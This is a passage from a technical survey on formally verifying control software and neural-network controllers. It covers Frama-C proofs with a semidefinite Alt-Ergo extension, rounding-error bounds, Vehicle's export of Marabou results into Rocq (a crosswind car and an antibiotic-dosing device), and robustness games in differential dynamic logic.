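$$\alpha^2\,\varphi^{\mathsf T}X\varphi + 2\varphi^{\mathsf T}Y\vartheta - \vartheta^{\mathsf T}X\vartheta \ge 0,\qquad X \succeq 0,\quad Y^{\mathsf T} = -Y.$$

Substituting $\vartheta = \delta\varphi$ eliminates the middle term and leaves $(\alpha^2 - \delta^2)\,\varphi^{\mathsf T}X\varphi$, which is never negative. Control theorists call such conditions integral quadratic constraints because the general version bounds a sum over all time. Khalife and colleagues use a stricter version that holds at every time step, so it can be written as an ordinary precondition. This gives the solver one more quadratic inequality that needs a multiplier.

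The table shows which prover handled each formula. Alt-Ergo-Poly is the version of Alt-Ergo with the semidefinite extension.

| Program | States | Formulas | Qed | Alt-Ergo-Poly | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft controller alone | 16 | 24 | 20 | 4 (18–65 s) | – |
| Underwater vehicle controller alone | 12 | 24 | 20 | 4 (18–65 s) | – |
| Hovercraft with its controller | 6 in the plant | 11 | 9 | 2 (18–21 s) | – |
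| Two-body system, model of the controller | 4 | 8 | 5 | – | Alt-Ergo 1, Z3 2 |
| Two-body system with its controller | 4 in the plant, 4 in the controller | 7 | 5 | 2 (0.6 s) | – |

No proof assistant was involved. The printed results for the aircraft and the underwater vehicle are identical to the millisecond, although the controllers differ in size, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

The two-body system took two stages because its controller also depends on δ. Khalife and colleagues replaced the controller with a model that treats δ through a quadratic constraint, then proved that the model includes every behavior of the real code. This proof assumes as an axiom that a certain 5 × 5 matrix is positive semidefinite. They suggest supporting such an axiom either with a proof in another tool, KeYmaera X, or by computing the eigenvalues numerically and accepting a small error. The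 second option would rely on the kind of unproved numerical claim that the method is meant to remove. The exact pivot test from the spacecraft proofs could prove the axiom if the matrix has rational entries and is positive definite.

The hovercraft model simplifies nonlinear equations and is accurate only while the heading error stays below 30°. The ellipsoid limits the heading error to 14.3°, which is within that range. However, nobody has proved a bound on the difference between the model and the nonlinear equations.

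### Doubles treated as real numbers

The variables in the C code are 64-bit floating-point numbers (`double` in C), but the formula for the three-state controller is about real numbers. Khalife and colleagues run WP with the option `-wp-model real`, which makes it treat every floating-point operation as exact. To cover rounding, they prove a slightly stronger postcondition. If each of the $n$ new state values is off by at most $e$, it is enough to prove $V(x') \le \alpha$ for the exact values, where

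$$\alpha = 1 - n\,e\,\lambda_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}} + n\,e\right)$$

and $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix of $V$. The rounded state then satisfies $V \le 1$.

For the three-state controller, the eigenvalues are about 3.01 and 14.49. Each new value is a sum of four products whose absolute values add up to less than 0.55, and each product goes through at most five roundings, including the rounding of its coefficient. So $e$ is about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, and rounding reduces α below 1 by only $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$. The slack of $10^{-5}$ is much larger than this reduction. With 32-bit numbers, the reduction would be about $8 \times 10^{-6}$, which is most of the slack.

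In a closed loop, the ghost variables represent physical quantities, so they have no rounding errors. But the command $u$ has a rounding error that affects the plant, so the postcondition covers every command within that error of the exact command.

Khalife and colleagues compute $e$ and α separately and write the result into the annotation. Frama-C doesn't prove the bound $e$, so a mistake in that computation would make the proof cover less rounding error than the program has. Roux has formalised a similar rounding argument in Rocq. The 2013 toolchain doesn't cover the controller's rounding errors, because its two rules are sound only for real numbers.

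### What "valid" rests on

According to OCamlPro's documentation, Alt-Ergo reports "Valid", "Invalid" or "I don't know", together with the time and the number of steps. Frama-C accepts "Valid" without a certificate that a second program could check.

The trusted base here includes the SMT solver, the translation from C by WP and Why3, and OSDP's validation code. The whole OSDP library has about 5,000 lines of OCaml and 1,000 of C. ValidSDP's Rocq proof shows that the validation method is sound, but doesn't cover OSDP's OCaml implementation of it.

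Alt-Ergo itself may have bugs. Version 2.4.3, from April 2023, fixed soundness issues in the arithmetic reasoner, according to the release notes in *package alt-ergo*. It is unclear whether those issues affected version 1.30, on which the extension is based.

Proving the main inequality in Rocq with `validsdp` would remove Alt-Ergo from the trusted base for that formula, but WP and Why3 would still have to be trusted.

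Automation is also less reliable than it appears from the results table. Khalife and colleagues say they can't always predict whether Alt-Ergo-Poly will prove a property within Frama-C, even when they have already validated it mathematically. They suggest that extra annotations could help.

The C programs in these experiments are all conventional controllers, not neural networks translated into C like those in the section on floating-point networks. A ReLU in C is a choice between two cases, so the formula for a network would contain the same case splits as Marabou's queries.

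## From a network bound to a system proof: Vehicle and Rocq

When a neural network is the controller, a safety proof needs facts about both the network and the system around it. The verifiers in the earlier sections bound a network's output over a set of inputs, but those inputs are scaled numbers, often between 0 and 1, and the bound covers a single evaluation. A safety claim is about physical quantities, such as distances in metres or drug concentrations, and it has to hold for as long as the system runs.

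### A car in a crosswind

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car on a straight road whose edges are 3 metres from the centre line. At each tick, the speed of a crosswind changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's position to within 0.25. The network receives the latest reading $s_n$ and the previous one $s_{n-1}$, and returns a change $c_n$ in the car's sideways velocity.

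A bound on the output alone can't keep the car on the road. A network that always returns 0 satisfies any bound of the form $|c_n| \le b$, but a steady wind would blow its car off the road. The proof needs the output to depend on the readings in the right way:

$$|c_n + 2s_n - s_{n-1}| < 1.25\quad\text{whenever } |s_n| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s_{n-1}| \le 3.25.$$

Let $p_n$ be the car's position, $e_n$ the sensor's error and $d_n$ the change in wind speed. The car's next movement differs from its last one, $p_n - p_{n-1}$, only by $c_n$ and $d_{n+1}$, so

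$$p_{n+1} = 2p_n - p_{n-1} + c_n + d_{n+1} = (c_n + 2s_n - s_{n-1}) - 2e_n + e_{n-1} + d_{n+1}.$$

The bracket is below 1.25 in absolute value, the sensor errors add at most 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The total is below 3, so the car is still on the road and its next reading is within ±3.25. The same bounds then apply at the next step, so by induction the car never leaves the road.

The software scales each reading $s$ from metres to $(s+4)/8$ before passing it to the network. In terms of the scaled readings $x_0$ and $x_1$ and the output $y$, Marabou has to show that no inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 give $y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \ge 5.25$ or $y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \le 2.75$. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect this statement to the one in metres. People usually write the property three times, for the training software, the verifier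 and the proof assistant, and trust that the versions agree.

### One specification, three outputs

Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler. The user writes the property once, in physical units, together with the scaling function.

For training, Vehicle turns the property into a loss function that measures how badly a network violates it. For example, a condition $a \le b$ can become $\max(0, a-b)$, which is 0 when the condition holds. Training reduces this loss but doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies the property. For verification, Vehicle eliminates the physical variables, sends the resulting queries to Marabou and translates any counterexample back into physical units. For the proof assistant, it writes the property as a formal statement that a system proof can use.

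Because Marabou accepts only linear constraints, Vehicle rejects nonlinear specifications and reports where the nonlinearity arises. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, another proof assistant, that the translations into loss functions and Marabou queries are sound, but they did not prove this for the translation into a proof assistant's language.

The first versions of Vehicle exported only to Agda. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car's safety in all four provers.

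### How Marabou's answer enters Rocq

The answer enters as an axiom, with no certificate for Rocq to check. For a drug-dosing network called `pk`, the exported file contains lines such as these:

```coq
Parameter pk : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safeFar : forall x, safeFarInput x -> safeFarOutput x.
```

The first line declares that some function `pk` exists, without giving its weights. The second asserts, as an axiom, one of the properties that Marabou verified. The trusted base therefore includes Rocq's kernel, the Vehicle compiler, and Marabou with its floating-point arithmetic. Rocq's command for listing assumptions would show the axiom, but not which network file it describes.

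A false answer from Marabou would not make False provable in Rocq, as long as some function satisfies the axioms. The theorem would still hold for every such function, but the deployed network would not be one of them. The Isabelle export makes the theorem's dependence on the property explicit by stating the property as a hypothesis instead of a global axiom.

Vehicle also has to detect if someone retrains the network after verification. It caches Marabou's results with a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does. The Agda export calls Vehicle to compare hashes, so the proof fails if the file has changed. Daggitt and colleagues list the Rocq export as integrated with the cache too, but the Rocq files they print contain plain axioms and no call to Vehicle.

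The compiler's place in the trusted base matters in practice. For the car, the Vehicle specification defines the scaling as $(x+4)/8$, and the Agda file keeps the brackets, but the Rocq file printed in the paper's appendix has $x + 4/8$. Rocq parses this as $x + \tfrac12$, so a reading of 3.25 becomes 3.75, far outside the range that Marabou checked. Rocq can't detect the mistake because the axiom is its only information about the network. Rocq would still accept a system proof that uses this definition, but the proof would be about a car whose software scales its readings wrongly.

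Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the two languages could disagree, but argue that the risk is low because Vehicle's language is small. They also prove on paper the soundness of the export step that decides which true-or-false expressions become computations in the prover and which become propositions. The missing brackets come from a later step that prints the result as Rocq code.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

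The largest Rocq proof concerns a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. Its network takes the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

The body absorbs the drug at a rate $k_a$ and eliminates it at a rate $k_e$. If $g$ is the amount not yet absorbed and $V_d$ the volume of blood, the standard model and its solution for a single dose $D$ are

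$$g' = -k_a g,\quad C' = \frac{k_a g}{V_d} - k_e C,\qquad C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_et} - e^{-k_at}\right).$$

The Rocq proof starts from the solution and does not cover its derivation from the differential equations. The concentration rises to a peak at $t^* = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$ and then falls towards zero. The exported file uses $k_a = 4.5$, $k_e = 3.5$, $V_d = 10$, a safe limit of 30 and an interval of 2 between doses. With these values, the concentration peaks at about $0.0415D$ when $t$ is about 0.25.

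The network $N$ has to satisfy

$$c + C(N(x), t^*) \le 30$$

for every permitted input $x$, where $c$ is the current concentration. The new dose's peak, added to what is already in the blood, must stay within the limit.

Induction on the number of doses extends this to all times. The induction hypothesis covers all times before the latest dose. After that dose, every earlier dose is past its peak because doses are more than $t^*$ apart, so the earlier doses together contribute at most $c$, their total when the device gave the latest dose. The latest dose contributes at most its own peak, so the network's property bounds the sum by 30. The exponential decay comes from the drug model, and the network's property limits how much each dose adds. Daggitt and colleagues expect the same method to work for other systems with exponential decay.

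MathComp Analysis, a Rocq library for real analysis, supplied about 25 lemmas on derivatives, 20 on limits and continuity, and 20 on exponentials and logarithms. The proof uses them to show where the concentration peaks and that it falls afterwards. The formula for $C$ is negative before a dose, so the model uses $\max(0, C)$, and the proof therefore also needed a new lemma about the derivative of the maximum of two functions.

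The exponentials at $t^*$ are irrational, and Vehicle can't express them. The specification instead uses fractions as bounds, with $e^{-k_et^*}$ between 0.4149 and 0.4150 and $e^{-k_at^*}$ between 0.3227 and 0.3228. This also makes the property linear in the network's output, as Marabou requires. CoqInterval's `interval` tactic, which the proof calls ten times, proves these bounds. The whole proof is about 1,200 lines long.

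The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs and 9,089 weights and biases. Marabou verified it, but Daggitt and colleagues don't report how long this took. They trained it with Vehicle's loss function to show that the specification can be met, so the network is not evidence that such a device would treat patients well. A network that always returned a dose of 0.0005 would also satisfy every exported property.

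### A mismatch at the limit

The axioms in the exported file differ slightly from the property that the Rocq theorem assumes. To prove a claim of the form "at most 30", Marabou would have to search for outputs strictly above 30, and it has limited support for strict inequalities. The exported properties therefore say "below 30". If the concentration is already exactly 30, this would require a negative dose, so the specification splits the range:

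- from 0 to 29.7, the current concentration plus the new peak is below 30;
- from 29.7 to 30, the dose is below 0.001;
- throughout the range, the dose is greater than 0.

At a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose takes the total above 30, so these axioms contradict the theorem's assumption there. The overshoot is at most about 0.00004, and the theorem's conclusion still holds for these parameters by a different argument. After an interval of 2, almost all of a dose has gone and the total left from all earlier doses is below 0.3, so only the first of the three properties matters for later doses.

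The model's total also counts only the drug from the device's own doses. It leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although that drug affects the first dose.

### Rounding as an opponent

The Vehicle proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. Separate work allows for errors in the sensors, the network's arithmetic and the actuators.

It uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix ordinary assignments with differential equations. The formula $[\alpha]\psi$ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. For a car following another at distance $p$, with relative velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$, the safety claim is

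$$\text{init} \;\to\; \left[\left(\text{control};\ \{p' = v,\ v' = -a\} \text{ for at most } T \text{ seconds}\right)^*\right] p > 0,$$

where the star means that the loop can repeat any number of times.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects such proofs to networks. An engineer first proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that a control envelope is safe. The envelope is a rule that permits a range of actions in each state, such as any acceleration that leaves room to brake. A tool then turns the envelope into an arithmetic formula. The network is safe if its output satisfies this formula in every state covered by the proof's loop invariant. These formulas often contain products of variables, so the team built N³V, a verifier that handles polynomials.

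*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) accounts for errors by treating the problem as a game between two players. Demon chooses the control actions, and Angel chooses the errors (within given limits) and the environment's behaviour. An envelope is robust if Demon always has a permitted action that stays safe whatever Angel does. A network is safe if Demon always wins by taking the network's actions.

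Their introductory example is a robot at distance $p$ from a wall. Every second it chooses a velocity $v$ towards the wall, which is safe if $v \le p$. An envelope that allows only $v \ge 0$ isn't robust, because at the wall the robot can only stand still, and the slightest error then causes a collision. Allowing the robot to back away solves this.

The robot's controller is $v = M - 100/(p+10)$. With $M = 10$, this equals $10p/(p+10)$, which never exceeds $p$, so the controller is safe in exact arithmetic but leaves no margin for error at the wall. With $M = 9.5$, every velocity is lower by 0.5. If the sensor reads up to 0.25 too high, the controller outputs at most $(p + 0.25) - 0.5 = p - 0.25$. An error of 0.25 in the velocity raises this to at most $p$, so the robot still stops in time.

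For classifiers, Murray computes the size of the rounding error and then tests whether the margin covers it. Teuber and colleagues instead first prove how much error the system tolerates, then use a program called Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose error stays within that limit. For the robot, 32-bit code has an error of at most $5.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and takes 68 processor cycles. Since the proof holds for errors up to 0.25, numbers of at most 17 bits are enough, and the code then takes 30 cycles.

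The larger case studies are two cruise controllers and two networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system. The table gives the tolerated error and the time for each step.

| Controller | ReLUs | Tolerated error | Verified without errors | Verified with errors | Code generation | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 256 | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
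| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 270 | $25^{-3}$ | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 270 | $25^{-3}$ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

The game exposed a fault in the continuous cruise controller. Its published envelope was safe in exact arithmetic but relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues changed the envelope and proved the new one robust. In the other three cases, the network chooses from a fixed list of actions, and even a tiny error can change its choice when two actions are nearly tied. The proof must show that this happens only where both actions are safe. The two aircraft networks belong to a larger set that is unsafe as a whole, even in exact arithmetic.

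Choosing a separate precision for each variable saved much less here than for the robot. It reduced the total number of bits by 2 to 6% and the running time by less than 1%.

The trusted base for these results is large. It includes KeYmaera X, the computer algebra system Mathematica, N³V and the solvers inside it, Daisy, the scripts that adapt Daisy's code for networks, and the hardware compiler.

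### One language or several tools

The reasons for combining separate tools are mostly practical. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant have a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers handle millions. Proof assistants also can't train networks. Automated tools that analyse a network and its environment together avoid having to join two proofs, but they rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps. Proofs about the car and the dosing device need induction, which proof assistants do well.

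Combining tools through a shared language also saves work. Vehicle's connections to training software and verifiers take about 64,000 lines of code, and without Vehicle, the developers of each proof assistant would have to build those connections themselves. Adding a proof assistant to Vehicle takes fewer than 1,000 lines in the compiler, plus a supporting library.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a single language for training, implementation and proof as the ideal. If a specification in such a language required real numbers, a program using floating-point numbers would fail the type checker, because floating-point arithmetic doesn't satisfy the laws of the reals. A single language would also prevent errors in translation between tools, such as a dropped pair of brackets. They concede that it would have to compete with established training software and that checking such detailed types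 efficiently is still difficult. For now, they recommend separate tools with formally specified interfaces and certificates. They say this would not close the gap between real and floating-point networks.

Another objection is that a system proof can't use anything about the network except the exported property. Daggitt and colleagues reply that they know of no practical case that needs more, and that a network with meaningful parts could be split into several networks, each with its own specification.

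The most direct objection to Vehicle's approach is that it gives Rocq an axiom instead of a proof. It is still an improvement on the earlier work on cruise control and aircraft, where the final step from the network result to the system theorem was done by hand. Daggitt and colleagues suggest replacing the axioms with certificates, using the Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs. This may be feasible, as the dosing network has 192 ReLUs and the larger of the two networks tested with that checker has 137. A certificate for Marabou's query would remove the need to trust Marabou, but it wouldn't catch the missing brackets in the Rocq file. To catch those, the proof assistant would also need the network's weights and a proof that the certificate implies the exported property, including its scaling.
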